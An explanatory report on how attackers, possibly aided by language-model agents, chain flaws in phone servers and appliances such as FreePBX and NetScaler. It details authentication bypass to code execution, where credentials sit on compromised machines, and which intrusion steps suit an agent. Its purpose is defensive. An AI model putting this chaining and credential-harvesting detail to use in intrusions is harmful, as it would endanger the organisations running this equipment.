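# AI-assisted exploit chaining against old phone systems and other internet-facing equipment

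## Phone servers, appliances and the vocabulary of break-ins

AI-assisted exploit chaining is the use of a language model to find several weaknesses in computer equipment and exploit them in sequence, with each one giving the access required to exploit the next. The targets are mostly ordinary office equipment, such as the server that runs the telephones, the firewall in a branch, or the gateway staff use to log in from home. These machines accept connections from the open internet. Some have not been updated in years, and some still have the default password shared by every unit of that model.

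A private branch exchange, or PBX, is the phone server that routes an organisation's calls. It connects extensions to one another, shares a limited number of outside lines among them and usually runs the voicemail. When someone rings a hospital and presses 2 for radiology, the PBX sends the call to the right phone. A unified-communications server does the same and adds video meetings and chat.

### From closed lines to web software

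Older exchanges had their own wiring and ran proprietary software that could not communicate with other devices. NSA's *Deploying Secure Unified Communications/Voice and Video over IP Systems (Abridged)* (2021) explains that this kept them fairly isolated. Moving calls onto the ordinary data network saved money and allowed more features and central management, but it also put the phones on commodity software and open protocols that attackers already knew well from other targets. Today's PBX is usually a server with a web page for its administrator, and it can have the same bugs as any other web software.

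Many organisations buy their phone server as an appliance, a device or ready-made server sold for one job, whose inner workings the owner rarely sees. A small firm's firewall is a typical appliance: the owner knows its settings page but not which operating system it runs. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet that the US cybersecurity agency issued with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, uses the term "edge devices" for firewalls, routers, VPN gateways and other equipment at the boundary of a network.

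Equipment is internet-facing if anyone on the internet can connect to it. A phone server is internet-facing if its login page opens in a browser at any café, but not if it responds only inside the building.

Organisations leave phone servers open to outside access for several reasons. Some do it for travelling staff. In 1992 the US telecommunications regulator, the FCC, was already warning about PBX features that let salespeople ring in, enter a code and get an outside line at the company's expense. A PBX that exchanges calls with its phone company over the internet also has to accept some traffic from outside. Few organisations employ a PBX specialist, so contractors maintain the system remotely. *S 5.15 Shielding of external remote accesses of PBX systems*, an older guideline from the BSI, Germany's information-security agency, mentions owners who keep outside access open because they need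 the maker's help quickly in an emergency. UC Today's *Mitel Patches Critical Security Flaws* adds connections to other companies' software as a reason to put a management component online.

None of these people needs the equipment to be open to the whole internet. A contractor, for example, needs only one connection from one place. But restricting access takes some work, and leaving it open causes no trouble on the day of installation.

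### Why phone equipment ages badly

Organisations often keep a phone system for a decade or more, since they have little reason to replace one that still connects calls. Over that time it tends to become a legacy system, meaning equipment that its maker no longer supports or that was designed for a trusted network it is no longer on. For example, a 2009 exchange built for private office wiring and later connected to the internet is a legacy system even if it works perfectly.

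Responsibility for a phone server is also often unclear. Telephone staff used to manage the phones and IT staff the computers, but a PBX on the data network falls partly to both. An older Cisco design guide for the company's own phone products lists merging the existing voice and data security policies among the more difficult problems. If neither team feels responsible for the server, it can end up on nobody's inventory. The remedy is external attack-surface management, which means continuously finding, identifying, ranking and fixing everything an organisation exposes to the internet. For example, a city council might scan its own addresses every week, find a phone server still running for a library that closed years ago, and switch it off.

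A PBX is also more awkward to update than a laptop. Restarting it cuts off calls, possibly including emergency calls, and an update that goes wrong can leave a whole building without phones. NSA therefore advises owners to try each update on a test network and install it as soon as it passes. That is sound advice for an organisation with a test network, but a dental practice with one phone server has to choose between installing the update untested and the easier option of waiting.

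Makers also end support for old products or leave the business. Dialexia, a Canadian company, announced in June 2014 that it would end support for older versions of its Dial-Office phone server that September, giving owners about three months' notice. Toshiba dissolved its business-telephone division in the United States in 2017.

### Naming and ranking flaws

A 2025 flaw in FreePBX, a free web interface for running phone-server software, illustrates most of the terms. It is identified as CVE-2025-57819. A CVE is a public identifier for a known software flaw, used so that the software's maker, the press and the person installing the patch all know they mean the same flaw.

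According to Lee, in *CVE-2025-57819*, FreePBX did not properly clean input before using it in database commands. This allowed an authentication bypass, which means a stranger could use functions meant for logged-in users without a valid login. An attacker could then achieve remote code execution, which means running commands on the machine over the network, in this case with complete control of the system.

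The flaw scores 9.8 on CVSS, which rates how severe a single flaw could be on a scale from 0 to 10. Many high-scoring flaws are never exploited, but reports of real attacks using this one date from 21 August 2025, and CISA has added it to its KEV catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

CVSS also rates flaws one at a time, which limits its usefulness for assessing exploit chains. An exploit chain is several weaknesses used in sequence, each giving the access that the next one needs. For example, a factory password opens the management page, and a flaw behind that page then lets the intruder run commands. A later FreePBX flaw, which scores 8.6, works only for someone who has already logged in, but that condition gives much less protection if the server still has its factory password. Lee, citing the security company Fortinet, notes that attackers have been using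 this flaw since December 2025.

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the product's maker has issued a fix. If intruders exploit a firewall bug in March and the maker releases a fix in April, the March attacks used a zero-day, but attacks in June work only on firewalls that haven't been updated.

That difference matters throughout, because the evidence on AI-assisted attacks concerns equipment in quite different states of repair:

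- Unsupported equipment gets no more fixes. CISA applies the word once a maker has stopped both monitoring a device for defects and issuing patches for it. The owner can replace it or shield it.
- Supported but unpatched equipment has a fix waiting that nobody has installed. Zorz (2026), in *Exploitation of Sangoma Switchvox flaw is underway (CVE-2026-9586)*, reported on an attacker who was going after internet-facing Switchvox phone servers through a flaw that already had a patch.
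- Fully patched equipment has every fix its maker has issued. It can still fall to a zero-day, or to a bad password.

Some products are still supported, but their owners cannot get security patches directly. When Mitel fixed a serious flaw in its MX-ONE phone system in 2025, the security company Arctic Wolf noted that customers on version 7.3 and above had to request patches through their authorised service partner, and that Mitel provided them at its discretion.

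### Four kinds of bad password

Default credentials are the user name and password that a maker sets on every unit of a product. If a phone server's manual prints the default administrator password, anyone who finds the manual can log in to every unit whose owner hasn't changed the password. The BSI's *S 4.7 Change of preset passwords* says that many PBX systems ship with default passwords and tells owners to change them before first use at the latest.

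Hard-coded credentials are worse because the maker has built them into the product and the owner cannot change them. An example would be a maintenance account with a fixed password, which the maker added so that its technicians could always get in. The owner may not know the account exists, and only new software from the maker will remove it.

A weak credential is one the owner chose badly. Deutsche Telekom's *Risks to VoIP phone systems*, for example, warns against PINs that resemble the extension number. A leaked credential is one that somebody else has a copy of, perhaps from a break-in at the contractor who maintains the phones, and it won't keep intruders out even if it is long and random.

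A password's complexity gives it little protection by itself. *The 5060 Siege* describes a decoy phone server that the security company CloudSEK kept online for 18 days. The company worked out 96% of the passwords that attackers tried on it. The list contained 277,632 different passwords, which tended to be of medium or high complexity. Some of the traffic also replayed login exchanges that attackers had taken from real phone systems.

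### Scripts and agents

Attackers automated the search for phone servers long before language models were useful to them. CloudSEK's decoy received 1,869,521 password attempts, an average of more than one a second, and 89,465 attempts to place calls. The tools used the names of various brands of telephone equipment, but their behaviour stayed the same, down to one fixed contact entry that appeared in nearly 3.4 million requests. OffSeq's *The honeypot that gets robbed*, a 2026 report by another security company on its own decoys, describes similar repetition, with the phone number that attackers tried most often in June still the most common in August.

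A fixed script carries out steps that its author wrote in advance. It can branch ("if this fails, try that"), but only where the author anticipated the need.

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools in a loop, so that it acts, reads the result and chooses its next action. When a script reaches a login page for a product it wasn't written to handle, it records a failure and goes on to the next address. An agent can read the page, guess what the product is, try something based on that guess and change course if it doesn't work. It can also guess wrong and lose an hour on a page the script would have skipped.

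In practice the two overlap. An agent can write and launch a script, and a person can approve an agent's every move or leave it alone overnight, so "AI-assisted" covers a wide range of arrangements. Cost probably leads attackers to combine scripts and agents, using scripts to scan for machines and agents to work on the ones they find. One machine in OffSeq's sample had numbered its requests past fourteen million, at almost no expense to its operator, whereas every step an agent takes requires running a large model.

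High attack volume is therefore poor evidence of AI. All the activity in the flood that CloudSEK recorded could have been produced without a language model. Signs that the attacker adapted to what it found on a particular machine are better evidence, though a skilled human leaves those too.

### What an intruder gains from a phone server

The attacker's most direct gain is money from toll fraud, which means placing calls on someone else's phone system so that the owner gets the bill. The usual arrangement, according to OffSeq, is international revenue share fraud. A dealer offers phone numbers that pay a share of the charge for each incoming minute. The fraudster acquires some of these numbers and makes a hacked PBX call them repeatedly. A dishonest carrier along the route diverts the calls to the dealer, and the participants split the proceeds. This is an established market. OffSeq cites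 an academic survey that collected 3.14 million test numbers, covering 238 countries, from about a dozen dealers' websites.

The share per minute can be a fraction of a cent, so the fraud depends on volume. Attackers prefer to place the calls at night or over a weekend, when nobody is watching the bill. In one case that OffSeq cites, they placed 11,000 calls in 46 hours, about four a minute, and ran up more than $120,000. A small American architecture firm got a bill of roughly $166,000 for one weekend. Internet telephony made this worse. On an old exchange, as NSA points out, the number of hijacked lines limited the damage, but one hijacked line on a modern system can carry many calls at once.

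Phone system owners generally have to pay for fraudulent calls. The *Phone and Long Distance Terms & Policies* of Consolidated Communications, an American phone company, gives two reasons: the customer controls access to the system, and the company must pay the foreign carrier's share of the charge even if the call was fraudulent.

Industry totals are a poor guide to losses from hacked phone servers. TNS's *The Telecom Fraud Landscape in 2026* reports a survey figure of $41.82 billion in losses for 2025, up from $38.95 billion in 2023, but that figure also includes text-message scams and many other kinds of fraud.

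Toll fraud is possible without a software flaw if the phone system will place calls for a stranger. Other intruders want the data on the server. Lee lists call recordings, voicemail and records of who called whom, all useful to a criminal who plans to phone an employee and impersonate a colleague. Systems that combine voicemail, fax and email are especially valuable to these intruders. NSA adds that an intruder may be able to listen in on a room through the conferencing equipment.

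The phone server's position on the network may matter more to the rest of the organisation than anything stored on it. Herden, Hoff and van Laak (2025), in *Neue Veröffentlichung des BSI zur modernen organisationsinternen Telekommunikation*, quote the BSI's comparison of a phone system to a spider in the middle of a large web of applications and systems. An intruder who controls the phone system can try to reach the systems connected to it. An older BSI guideline, *S 2.27 Maintenance of a PBX system*, warned that if the PBX is on the office network, whoever gets in through its maintenance connection may reach that network too. From there an attacker can steal files or install ransomware on machines unrelated to telephones.

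## How several weaknesses combine into one break-in

A single flaw rarely gets an intruder from the internet to an organisation's files, so intruders combine several. They usually start by reaching a function without logging in, then gain the ability to run commands, collect credentials, and use them on other machines.

### From the login page to the rest of the network

An authentication bypass or a default password gives an intruder access to administrator pages. These pages can do a lot, and their programmers may have assumed that only trusted staff would type into them. The best defence is to stop strangers from connecting to these pages. Lee notes that the FreePBX zero-day of August 2025 posed no risk to an unpatched server if attackers couldn't reach its administrator page. A patch or a new password also blocks this step, but only for the one weakness it fixes.

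From an administrator's page, the intruder looks for a way to run commands. In a command injection, the operating system runs text typed into a form as a command. In an unrestricted file upload, the server accepts a program in place of, say, a desk phone update. Intruders often upload a web shell, a hidden page that runs any command sent to it.

Commands run this way often have limited rights at first. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-64328 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of flaws, the FreePBX flaw that attackers have used since December 2025 requires a login and gives them only the rights of the account that runs the phone software. Lee reports that these attackers installed a web shell, tried to gain full control of the machine, tampered with its logs and removed other intruders' web shells. Patching prevents this step too. If the owner can't patch, it helps to run the software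 under an account with few rights and to set an alert for new files in the web folder.

Once intruders can run commands on the server, they can search it for passwords, keys and other credentials that give access to other machines. Defenders can keep few credentials on the server and limit what each one gives access to.

An attacker may not need a flaw to use the credentials elsewhere. If the phone server holds a working password for the file server, even a recently patched file server will accept it. The owner can block this step by letting the phone server connect only to the few machines it needs, requiring a second proof of identity for logins, and raising an alarm when one of the phone server's accounts logs in from somewhere else.

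Intruders don't always need all four stages. Someone committing toll fraud can stop after the first, and some flaws expose credentials before the intruder has run any commands.

### A worked example: FreePBX in 2025

After the August zero-day, researchers at Horizon3.ai, a security-testing company, studied how the flaw worked. They found enough unreported flaws to fill three more entries, and told Sangoma, the company behind FreePBX, on 15 September. *Sangoma FreePBX Authentication Bypass and Remote Code Execution Vulnerabilities*, the company's summary, explains how the flaws can be combined.

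Two of the three entries cover flaws in Endpoint Manager, a FreePBX module for managing desk phones, and exploiting them normally requires a login. One entry covers database injections, in which text from a visitor runs as a command to the server's database. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reports 11 vulnerable inputs across four functions. The other entry covers an unrestricted file upload. By themselves, these flaws are useful mainly to a dishonest administrator or someone with a stolen password.

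The third entry is an authentication bypass, which exists only if the owner has switched FreePBX from its default method of checking logins to an older one. With the older method, FreePBX could treat a visitor as logged in without valid credentials, according to *CVE-2025-66039* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. An attacker without an account could then exploit the flaws that normally require a login. Horizon3.ai confirmed that this sequence ended in remote code execution.

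| Flaw | What it gives an attacker | Score (CVSS 4) | Normally needs a login? | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66039, authentication bypass | A logged-in session | 9.3 | No, but needs the non-default setting | 9 December 2025, in 16.0.44 and 17.0.23 |
| CVE-2025-61675, database injection | Reading and changing the database | 8.6 | Yes | 14 October 2025, in 16.0.92 and 17.0.6 |
| CVE-2025-61678, file upload | Running commands | 8.6 | Yes | 14 October 2025, in 16.0.92 and 17.0.6 |

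(For FreePBX 16, the later fix has the lower version number, apparently because FreePBX numbers its modules separately.)

Sangoma fixed the login-required flaws eight weeks before it fixed the bypass, so installing the October updates was enough to block this chain before the bypass became public. An owner who delayed those updates, reasoning that nobody outside had a login, was still vulnerable to the full chain on 9 December if the server used the older setting.

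Sangoma also removed the choice of login method from the settings page, so an owner who wants the older method now has to select it by typing a command. It told anyone who found the older method switched on by accident to check the whole system for signs of a break-in. Noah King, the Horizon3.ai researcher who found the flaws, cautioned that the "underlying vulnerable code is still present" and relies on the login layers in front of it for protection, according to The Hacker News. The fix makes the dangerous setting hard to choose by mistake, but a server that still uses it has less protection than one on the default.

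There is little sign that this chain did much harm. Horizon3.ai found that none of the customers in its rapid-response programme were exposed to the new flaws, largely because few used the older setting, though companies that pay for security testing are probably more careful than most. CISA's assessment of 17 December, reproduced in GCVE (2025), another public database of flaws, rated the bypass as automatable and its potential impact as total, but recorded no exploitation. The August zero-day was worse in practice because it worked on the default setting. The later flaws are more useful for showing how chaining works than as an example of a real attack.

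### Where credentials are left

Intruders find credentials in the memory of running services, in memory that a flaw leaks to outsiders, and in stored settings. Each of these sources requires a different level of access and a different fix.

A running service has to hold some secrets in memory. For example, a phone server that emails voicemail recordings to staff may hold the mail server password in memory while it sends them. To read that password, an intruder normally needs to be running commands on the machine already, with enough rights to read the service's memory. Encrypting the disk doesn't help, because the service has to decrypt the password before using it. Limiting the rights an intruder would gain on the machine does help, as does giving the phone server a mail account that can send messages but not read anyone's inbox.

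A memory leak is more dangerous in one respect, because the outsider needs neither a login nor the ability to run commands. Several examples affect NetScaler, a Citrix appliance that many organisations use to let staff connect from home. In a memory overread, the appliance answers a malformed request with more of its memory than it should, which can include other people's secrets. The original "CitrixBleed" flaw dates from 2023, and CitrixBleed 2 followed in 2025. According to heise's *Critical security vulnerability in Citrix Gateway and Netscaler ADC*, CitrixBleed 2 let remote attackers intercept access tokens.

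These leaks are so useful to attackers because they can expose session tokens. A session token is a long random value that the appliance gives the browser after someone logs in, and it stands in for the password until the session ends. Anyone with a copy of the token can pass for that person without the password or the code from the employee's phone. Installing the patch stops further leaks but doesn't by itself cancel tokens already copied, so the owner also has to end every open session. FreePBX's advice on its authentication bypass included a similar step, rebooting the system to disconnect any sessions that intruders had opened.

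Citrix disclosed another overread, CVE-2026-3055, on 23 March 2026. CSA's *Critical Vulnerability in NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway* (2026), an alert from Singapore's cybersecurity agency, warned that it could expose session tokens or user credentials. Rapid7, a security company, said that Citrix had found the flaw in its own security review and that nobody was known to be exploiting it yet. Within days, attackers were known to be exploiting it, according to CyberScoop's *Citrix patches a new NetScaler flaw with echoes of CitrixBleed*.

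Researchers at the security company watchTowr found another flaw with the same root cause while reproducing the March one. Citrix patched it on 30 June as CVE-2026-8451. It affects appliances that handle single sign-on, where one login opens many services, so a leak there could be especially valuable to attackers. CyberScoop found no confirmed attacks on it at the time. CSA's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in NetScaler Products* (2026) lists one more overread, in a different part of the appliance, among the same batch of fixes. The critical NetScaler flaws that Citrix patched in November 2026 are of other kinds. The Hacker News' *Citrix Patches 12 NetScaler and Secure Access Client Flaws, Including Authentication Bypass* (2026) lists nine entries for memory overflow or corruption, which can crash or disrupt an appliance, and an authentication bypass in NetScaler Console, a related product.

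Stored settings are the most ordinary of the three. Many appliances connect to the staff directory, the central list of employees and their logins, so that people can use one password everywhere. The appliance often has its own account for looking people up in the directory, and it stores that account's password in its settings in a form it can read back. An intruder who controls the appliance may be able to read the password too, and an old backup may also contain it. Restarting the appliance clears its memory but not its settings.

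The damage depends mostly on which directory account the technician gave the appliance at installation. An account that can only look up names gives the intruder a staff list, while a directory administrator's account may let the intruder log in almost anywhere. After a break-in, the owner should change the password of every account stored on the appliance, even if there is no evidence that anyone read it.

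A vendor can also ship the same secret to every customer. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55739* (2025) describes FreePBX installations that shared the same private key, which works much like a default password for software. Someone with the key could forge proof of a login on other servers with the affected module set up for remote connections.

### Why scoring flaws one at a time misleads

NVD's *CVE-2025-61678 Detail* (2025) gives the FreePBX upload flaw a score of 8.6, calculated for an attacker who already has a high level of privilege. On a server that also has the authentication bypass, an attacker with no privileges can do the same damage, but the score stays the same because CVSS rates the flaw rather than the server. The bypass's score of 9.3 overstates the risk for the many owners who aren't vulnerable because they never changed the setting that enables it.

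Some people at FreePBX think flaws that require a login already score too high. In *Watch what we do with security fixes*, a post on the project's blog, Maj gives an example of a flaw that scores 10.0 under CVSS 4 if the attacker needs no login, and 9.4 if the attacker needs either an ordinary user's login or an administrator's. Maj proposes a formula that would give 7.2 for the ordinary user and 5.8 for the administrator. The reasoning is sensible because FreePBX administrators can already upload their own code, so a flaw that lets them run code gives them little they didn't have.

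But this works only if the login keeps attackers out. Maj was writing around the time Horizon3.ai reported the bypass, and an owner who ranked repairs by the proposed formula would have moved the upload flaw well down the list. Maj's numbers are better for a server with a secure login but worse for one without, and an owner can't tell from a general score which kind of server they have.

Flaws with modest severity scores can also give an attacker the missing login. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67513* (2025) describes a weak six-digit default password in FreePBX's Endpoint Manager. The flaw scores 6.9, so an organisation that fixes only flaws above 7 would leave it in place. Six digits allow a million combinations, and CloudSEK's decoy phone server received almost twice that many password attempts in 18 days. Depending on how the system is set up, the password may open a voicemail box or the administration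 of the desk phones.

The description attached to a score may be incomplete too. In July 2026, CSA said the NetScaler flaw CVE-2026-8452 could cause erratic behaviour and denial of service, meaning the appliance stops working. It scored 8.8, the same as the memory leak patched alongside it. Markovic (2026) reported in *Previously patched Citrix NetScaler flaw exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-8452)* that by late August attackers were using the flaw to install web shells, days after a public demonstration of the attack. An owner who left it unpatched because a brief outage seemed tolerable had left attackers a way to run commands on the appliance.

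FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, includes a section on chains in its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023). FIRST also helps to develop EPSS, an estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit a given flaw, which changes as conditions change. EPSS is better than CVSS for deciding what to fix this week, but it too rates flaws one by one. To assess a chain, the owner has to ask what a stranger can reach on this particular server, what that would give them, and what they could do with it next.

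### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a break-in has three stages: getting past the login, running commands and finding a password that works elsewhere. The attacker has one method for each stage, and each method works half the time. All three have to succeed, so the chance of a complete break-in is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

If the attacker has three methods for each stage, each still with an independent 50% chance of working, a stage fails only if all three methods fail. That happens 12.5% of the time, so each stage succeeds 87.5% of the time. The whole chain succeeds 0.875 × 0.875 × 0.875 of the time, or about 67%. In general, with *k* stages, *n* methods per stage and a chance *p* for each method, the chain's chance of success is (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)ᵏ.

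The attacker had more methods and kept trying them, although no single method became more effective. Repeated low-cost attempts help the attacker even when the methods are poor. If each method has a 10% chance of working, trying one at each of three stages leads to a break-in one time in a thousand, but trying up to twenty at each stage raises the chance to about 68%. A person paid by the hour might give up long before the twentieth idea, while an attacker using software that costs little to run has less reason to stop.

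Criminals who don't care which company they get money from can also try many targets. Even the original chain, with its 12.5% chance of success, has about a 93% chance of working at least once if tried on 20 unrelated companies.

Suppose there are three methods per stage and the owner has time to close three of the nine. Closing one at each stage lowers the attacker's chance of success from 67% to about 42%, while closing all three at a single stage lowers it to zero. This is a good argument for taking an administrator page off the internet, which can close every method of getting past its login at once, including methods nobody has discovered yet.

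Patching closes attack methods one at a time. In September 2026, CSA warned in *Active Exploitation of Vulnerability in NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway* (2026) that attackers were exploiting an authentication bypass in NetScaler. In October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Exploitation of Citrix NetScaler Zero-Day Hits Appliances Patched Days Earlier* that a new zero-day had emerged days after Citrix patched two other exploited flaws, and that attackers were using it against fully patched appliances.

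Real methods tend to succeed or fail together because the same owner, careful or careless, is responsible for the whole server, so the calculation is wrong to treat them as independent. In an extreme case, half of all servers are neglected and every method works on those, while no method works on the rest. The attacker then succeeds 50% of the time, whether with one method per stage or twenty. If the methods were independent, the attacker would succeed 12.5% of the time with one method per stage and 67% with three. The 67% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on real success rates. When methods succeed or fail together like this, attackers gain more from trying many servers than from persisting with one.

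Repeating a failed attempt doesn't give an attacker another method. A wrong password, for example, will still be wrong the second time. A flaw that leaks memory contents is an exception, because those contents change and a later request may return something new. Failed attempts can also make later ones harder by locking an account or alerting someone who then unplugs the server. Repeated attempts are easier to detect, but this helps the defender only if someone is monitoring the system.

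Flaws come in clusters. Horizon3.ai found its three FreePBX entries while studying the August flaw, and watchTowr found a NetScaler leak while studying an earlier one. Once someone has found a weakness in old software, they are more likely to find others nearby. Maj mentions that some of the FreePBX flaws fixed in 2025 had been in the code for more than ten years.

### Which steps suit a language model

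Much of a chain could already be automated without a language model. Scripts have long scanned for machines, identified software versions, guessed passwords and run known attacks against lists of addresses. Once someone has worked out a chain, ordinary software can often repeat it. Horizon3.ai added the FreePBX combinations to its automated customer test on 10 December 2025, the day after the bypass became public.

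A language model is more useful for working out the chain in the first place, which takes a lot of reading. The FreePBX flaws came out in separate advisories, eight weeks apart, and connecting them means noticing that one flaw removes the login that the others require. The heise article on the March 2026 NetScaler flaws made a similar connection, noting that attackers might be able to take over particular accounts by combining the memory leak with a second flaw that could mix up users' sessions. A model can search hundreds of advisories for such pairs, though it will also suggest pairs that don't work.

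Models are also suited to interpreting errors, for similar reasons. When an attempt fails, the server's reply may show that the version is wrong, a module is missing or the account lacks a permission. A model can interpret replies that a script's author did not foresee, then adapt public attack code to a slightly different version of the product. This probably matters most in the days after a demonstration becomes public, when many attackers have the same code and some don't understand it.

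A model can also use unstructured information it finds during a break-in. A script can save a password and try it on other machines, but it would probably ignore a technician's note in a settings file that the backup server still uses last year's administrator password. An agent that keeps a record of what it has read could connect that note, hours later, with a password from another file.

An agent can be suited to a task without being reliable at it, so controlled tests are needed to measure how often agents complete whole chains.

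Defenders can also use models to read code for flaws. Maj partly attributes the run of FreePBX fixes in 2025 to researchers' growing use of AI tools, and Citrix said its November 2026 updates followed a deeper review of its code with AI-assisted analysis. Each fix removes one method of attack, but only on machines whose owners install it.

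## How much old or default-password equipment can be reached

An attacker who wants to try an exploit chain on many targets needs a list of machines that will accept a connection. Researchers estimate how many such machines there are by scanning the internet, recording who attacks decoys, and counting machines that attackers have already taken over. Published counts for single phone products range from hundreds to the low tens of thousands, and most are less precise than they appear.

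### How a scan works

A scan usually has two phases. The scanner first sends a small probe to every address in a range, often all of the older IPv4 internet, and notes which addresses respond. It then opens a full connection to each of those and compares the reply, such as a login page or software name, with the known replies of particular products. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and Censys, a similar service, keep databases of the results.

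The first phase misses some machines. *Ten Years of ZMap* (2024), a retrospective on a free scanning tool, reports that sending only one probe misses about 2.7% of web servers, and that organisations using the same tool sometimes get different results. Identifying the product causes much bigger errors. In December 2024, after the security company watchTowr published flaws in Mitel's MiCollab communications software, the company and several news outlets reported about 16,000 MiCollab systems online. Censys' *December 17 Advisory* (2024) gave 8,899. Censys ran further searches but couldn't explain the gap, although a looser search found other Mitel phone products that often work alongside MiCollab. Both figures are now two years old, and they are better evidence of how far two careful counts can differ than of how many MiCollab systems are online today.

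A count can also miss machines when the vulnerable product is built into another one. In November 2026 attackers were exploiting a flaw in FreeSWITCH, a free telephone engine, and CISA gave US federal agencies until 12 November to deal with it. Bailey (2026), in *CVE-2026-116779*, points out that many businesses run FreeSWITCH without knowing it, because it came inside a phone system they bought under another name. A search for that name may not connect those systems with the flaw.

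### Decoys and patched machines in the count

Internet scans also pick up honeypots, which are decoy machines that imitate real products so that their operators can watch attacks. The worst known case concerns Confluence, a program that companies use for internal documents. In early 2024, a common Shodan search returned about 240,000 apparent Confluence servers. One decoy imitated three brands of equipment at once so that it would appear in the searches attackers use to build target lists. In *There Are Too Many Damn Honeypots*, Baines removed the fakes step by step and was left with about 4,200 servers. Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet and warns the owners of vulnerable machines, had counted about 11,100 that January, so even the plausible counts differed more than twofold.

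The share of false results varies widely between types of equipment, so there is no standard discount to apply to a raw count. About 98% of the apparent Confluence servers were fakes, but *Time-to-Lie* (2024) classified 2,811 of 3,176 apparent industrial controllers as real, which makes roughly one in nine a decoy. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) cut the apparent number of servers that store medical scans by 39% after removing decoys and other false responses. A raw count of phone servers could be nearly right or badly inflated.

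A count that excludes decoys still includes machines with the latest patches. Shadowserver (2026) warns of this for some of its figures, calling its count of 17,100 F5 access gateways in March 2026 "just a population assessment". The number of unpatched machines can be much smaller than the total. A press report collected in Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* gives nearly 10,000 SharePoint document servers online in 2026, of which just over 800 lacked the fixes for two flaws that year.

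A scanning service can check whether a machine is vulnerable by looking up the version number in its reply, or by sending a harmless request that only a vulnerable machine would handle in a particular way. The first method is easy but, on the best available evidence, very inaccurate. *Trust but Verify* (Huang, Griffioen and colleagues, 2025) found that over 95% of Shodan's version-based labels for 20 flaws were false positives. Makers sometimes add a security fix to an old version without changing its number, so a patched machine can look unpatched for years.

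Shodan's direct tests, by contrast, were mostly right about the machines they flagged as vulnerable, but they missed many that the researchers' own direct tests found. The researchers' tests also missed some. On machines the researchers had set up themselves with known flaws, the tests caught 79% of the vulnerable ones. The 20 version-based flaws were a small sample of the 8,199 that Shodan tracked that way, and Huang and colleagues don't treat them as representative. Still, with any claim that thousands of phone servers "are vulnerable," it's worth asking whether somebody tested them or only read the version number.

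In their medical study, Yaben and colleagues directly observed 3,979 real servers that accepted connections without a login. They also report that 1,551 of these have known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely, but that figure is less certain because it depends on identifying software versions. About half of the servers showed no sign of maintenance during five months of observation, and warning the owners led to only modest, short-term repairs.

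### Four thousand Switchvox systems

Sangoma also sells Switchvox, a phone system for small and medium-sized businesses. In April 2026 researchers at Horizon3.ai found a critical flaw that let an attacker run commands on the system's database without logging in. A second security company independently found the same flaw a little later. Sangoma released a fix on 14 July.

Horizon3.ai put decoy Switchvox systems online in May, before the fix existed. According to Zorz, the decoys recorded the first attempts to exploit the flaw on 30 August. These all came from one address, which attacked several decoys in quick succession. Within days, attacks were also coming from dozens of other addresses. Horizon3.ai reported that Shodan showed about 4,000 Switchvox systems online at that point, most of them in the United States.

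Zach Hanley, a Horizon3.ai researcher, concluded that attackers had probably tried most of the 4,000 already or soon would. That is a fair inference, since an attacker who hits several unrelated decoys in a row is probably working through a list. But we can't tell from this how many attempts succeeded. The 4,000 must include some systems with the July update and may include decoys, possibly Horizon3.ai's own.

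Patching speed gives a rough idea of how many systems were still unpatched when the attacks began, 47 days after the fix. Tenable's *Edge infrastructure under siege* cites Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, which found that the median time to install a patch had risen from 32 days to 43. An organisation at that median would have finished four days before the attacks started, but one that took more than 47 days would have been exposed. Verizon's figure covers many kinds of software, though, and small firms with one phone server may well be slower.

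Decoys gave a good indication of when this attack happened. They also recorded the intruders then installing what looked like a cryptominer, a program that uses the victim's computer to earn digital currency. Hanley thought the systems would be worth more as a way into the internal network.

Decoys are less reliable for measuring the amount of hostile activity. Yaben and colleagues found that the raw logs of their medical decoy overstated activity by up to 83%, because the software recorded unrelated traffic as visits. GreyNoise, which runs a large network of decoys, reported in *Threat Signals* that it saw 242,666 new scanning addresses in one week that appeared to be in Hong Kong, and that 99.7% of them never completed a connection. Decoys can also miss careful attackers. Most visitors who checked whether the medical decoy was working never tried to take data from it, perhaps because they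 recognised it as a fake.

### Servers already taken over

Counting compromised servers avoids the argument over version numbers because it relies on signs of an actual break-in. Early in 2026 the Shadowserver Foundation reported on Mastodon that it had found more than 900 addresses with compromised FreePBX servers, and the number was falling only very slightly, according to heise's *Hundreds of infected FreePBX instances online*. SecurityWeek's *900 Sangoma FreePBX Instances Infected With Web Shells* reports that about 400 were in the United States, with dozens each in countries including Brazil, Canada and Germany.

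Intruders had left web shells on these servers. Shadowserver thought they had probably got in through the FreePBX flaw that Sangoma had fixed in November 2025 and that attackers had been exploiting since December. The figure counts only addresses where the compromise was still visible from outside, so it leaves out servers that owners had cleaned or unplugged and any whose web shell was better hidden. The malware that Fortinet linked to this campaign also deleted the FreePBX module containing the flaw, so a hijacked server could appear safe in a later scan for the flaw.

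Some counts of compromised machines rely on more indirect evidence. On 30 April 2026, Shadowserver saw a jump in the number of machines attacking its decoys and inferred that at least 44,000 servers running cPanel, a tool for managing websites, had probably been compromised through a new flaw. Attacks coming from a server are weaker evidence of compromise than a web shell found on it.

### Passwords nobody changed

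An ordinary scan cannot count the devices that still use factory passwords, because the only sure test is to log in, and logging in to a stranger's equipment is illegal in many countries. Yaben and colleagues made no login attempts, and Huang and colleagues dropped one test because it required a username and password. Most of the evidence therefore comes from criminals who did log in, particularly from botnets, networks of hijacked devices controlled by one operator.

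The best-known example is Mirai, which spread in 2016 by trying factory passwords on cameras, home routers and similar devices. Its operators used the hijacked devices to knock websites and networks offline by flooding them with traffic. Variants are still in use. In October 2024, a Mirai-based botnet of only 13,000 devices sent 5.6 terabits of traffic per second at an internet provider in East Asia, according to CIS's *Critical Infrastructure Caught in a Botnet*.

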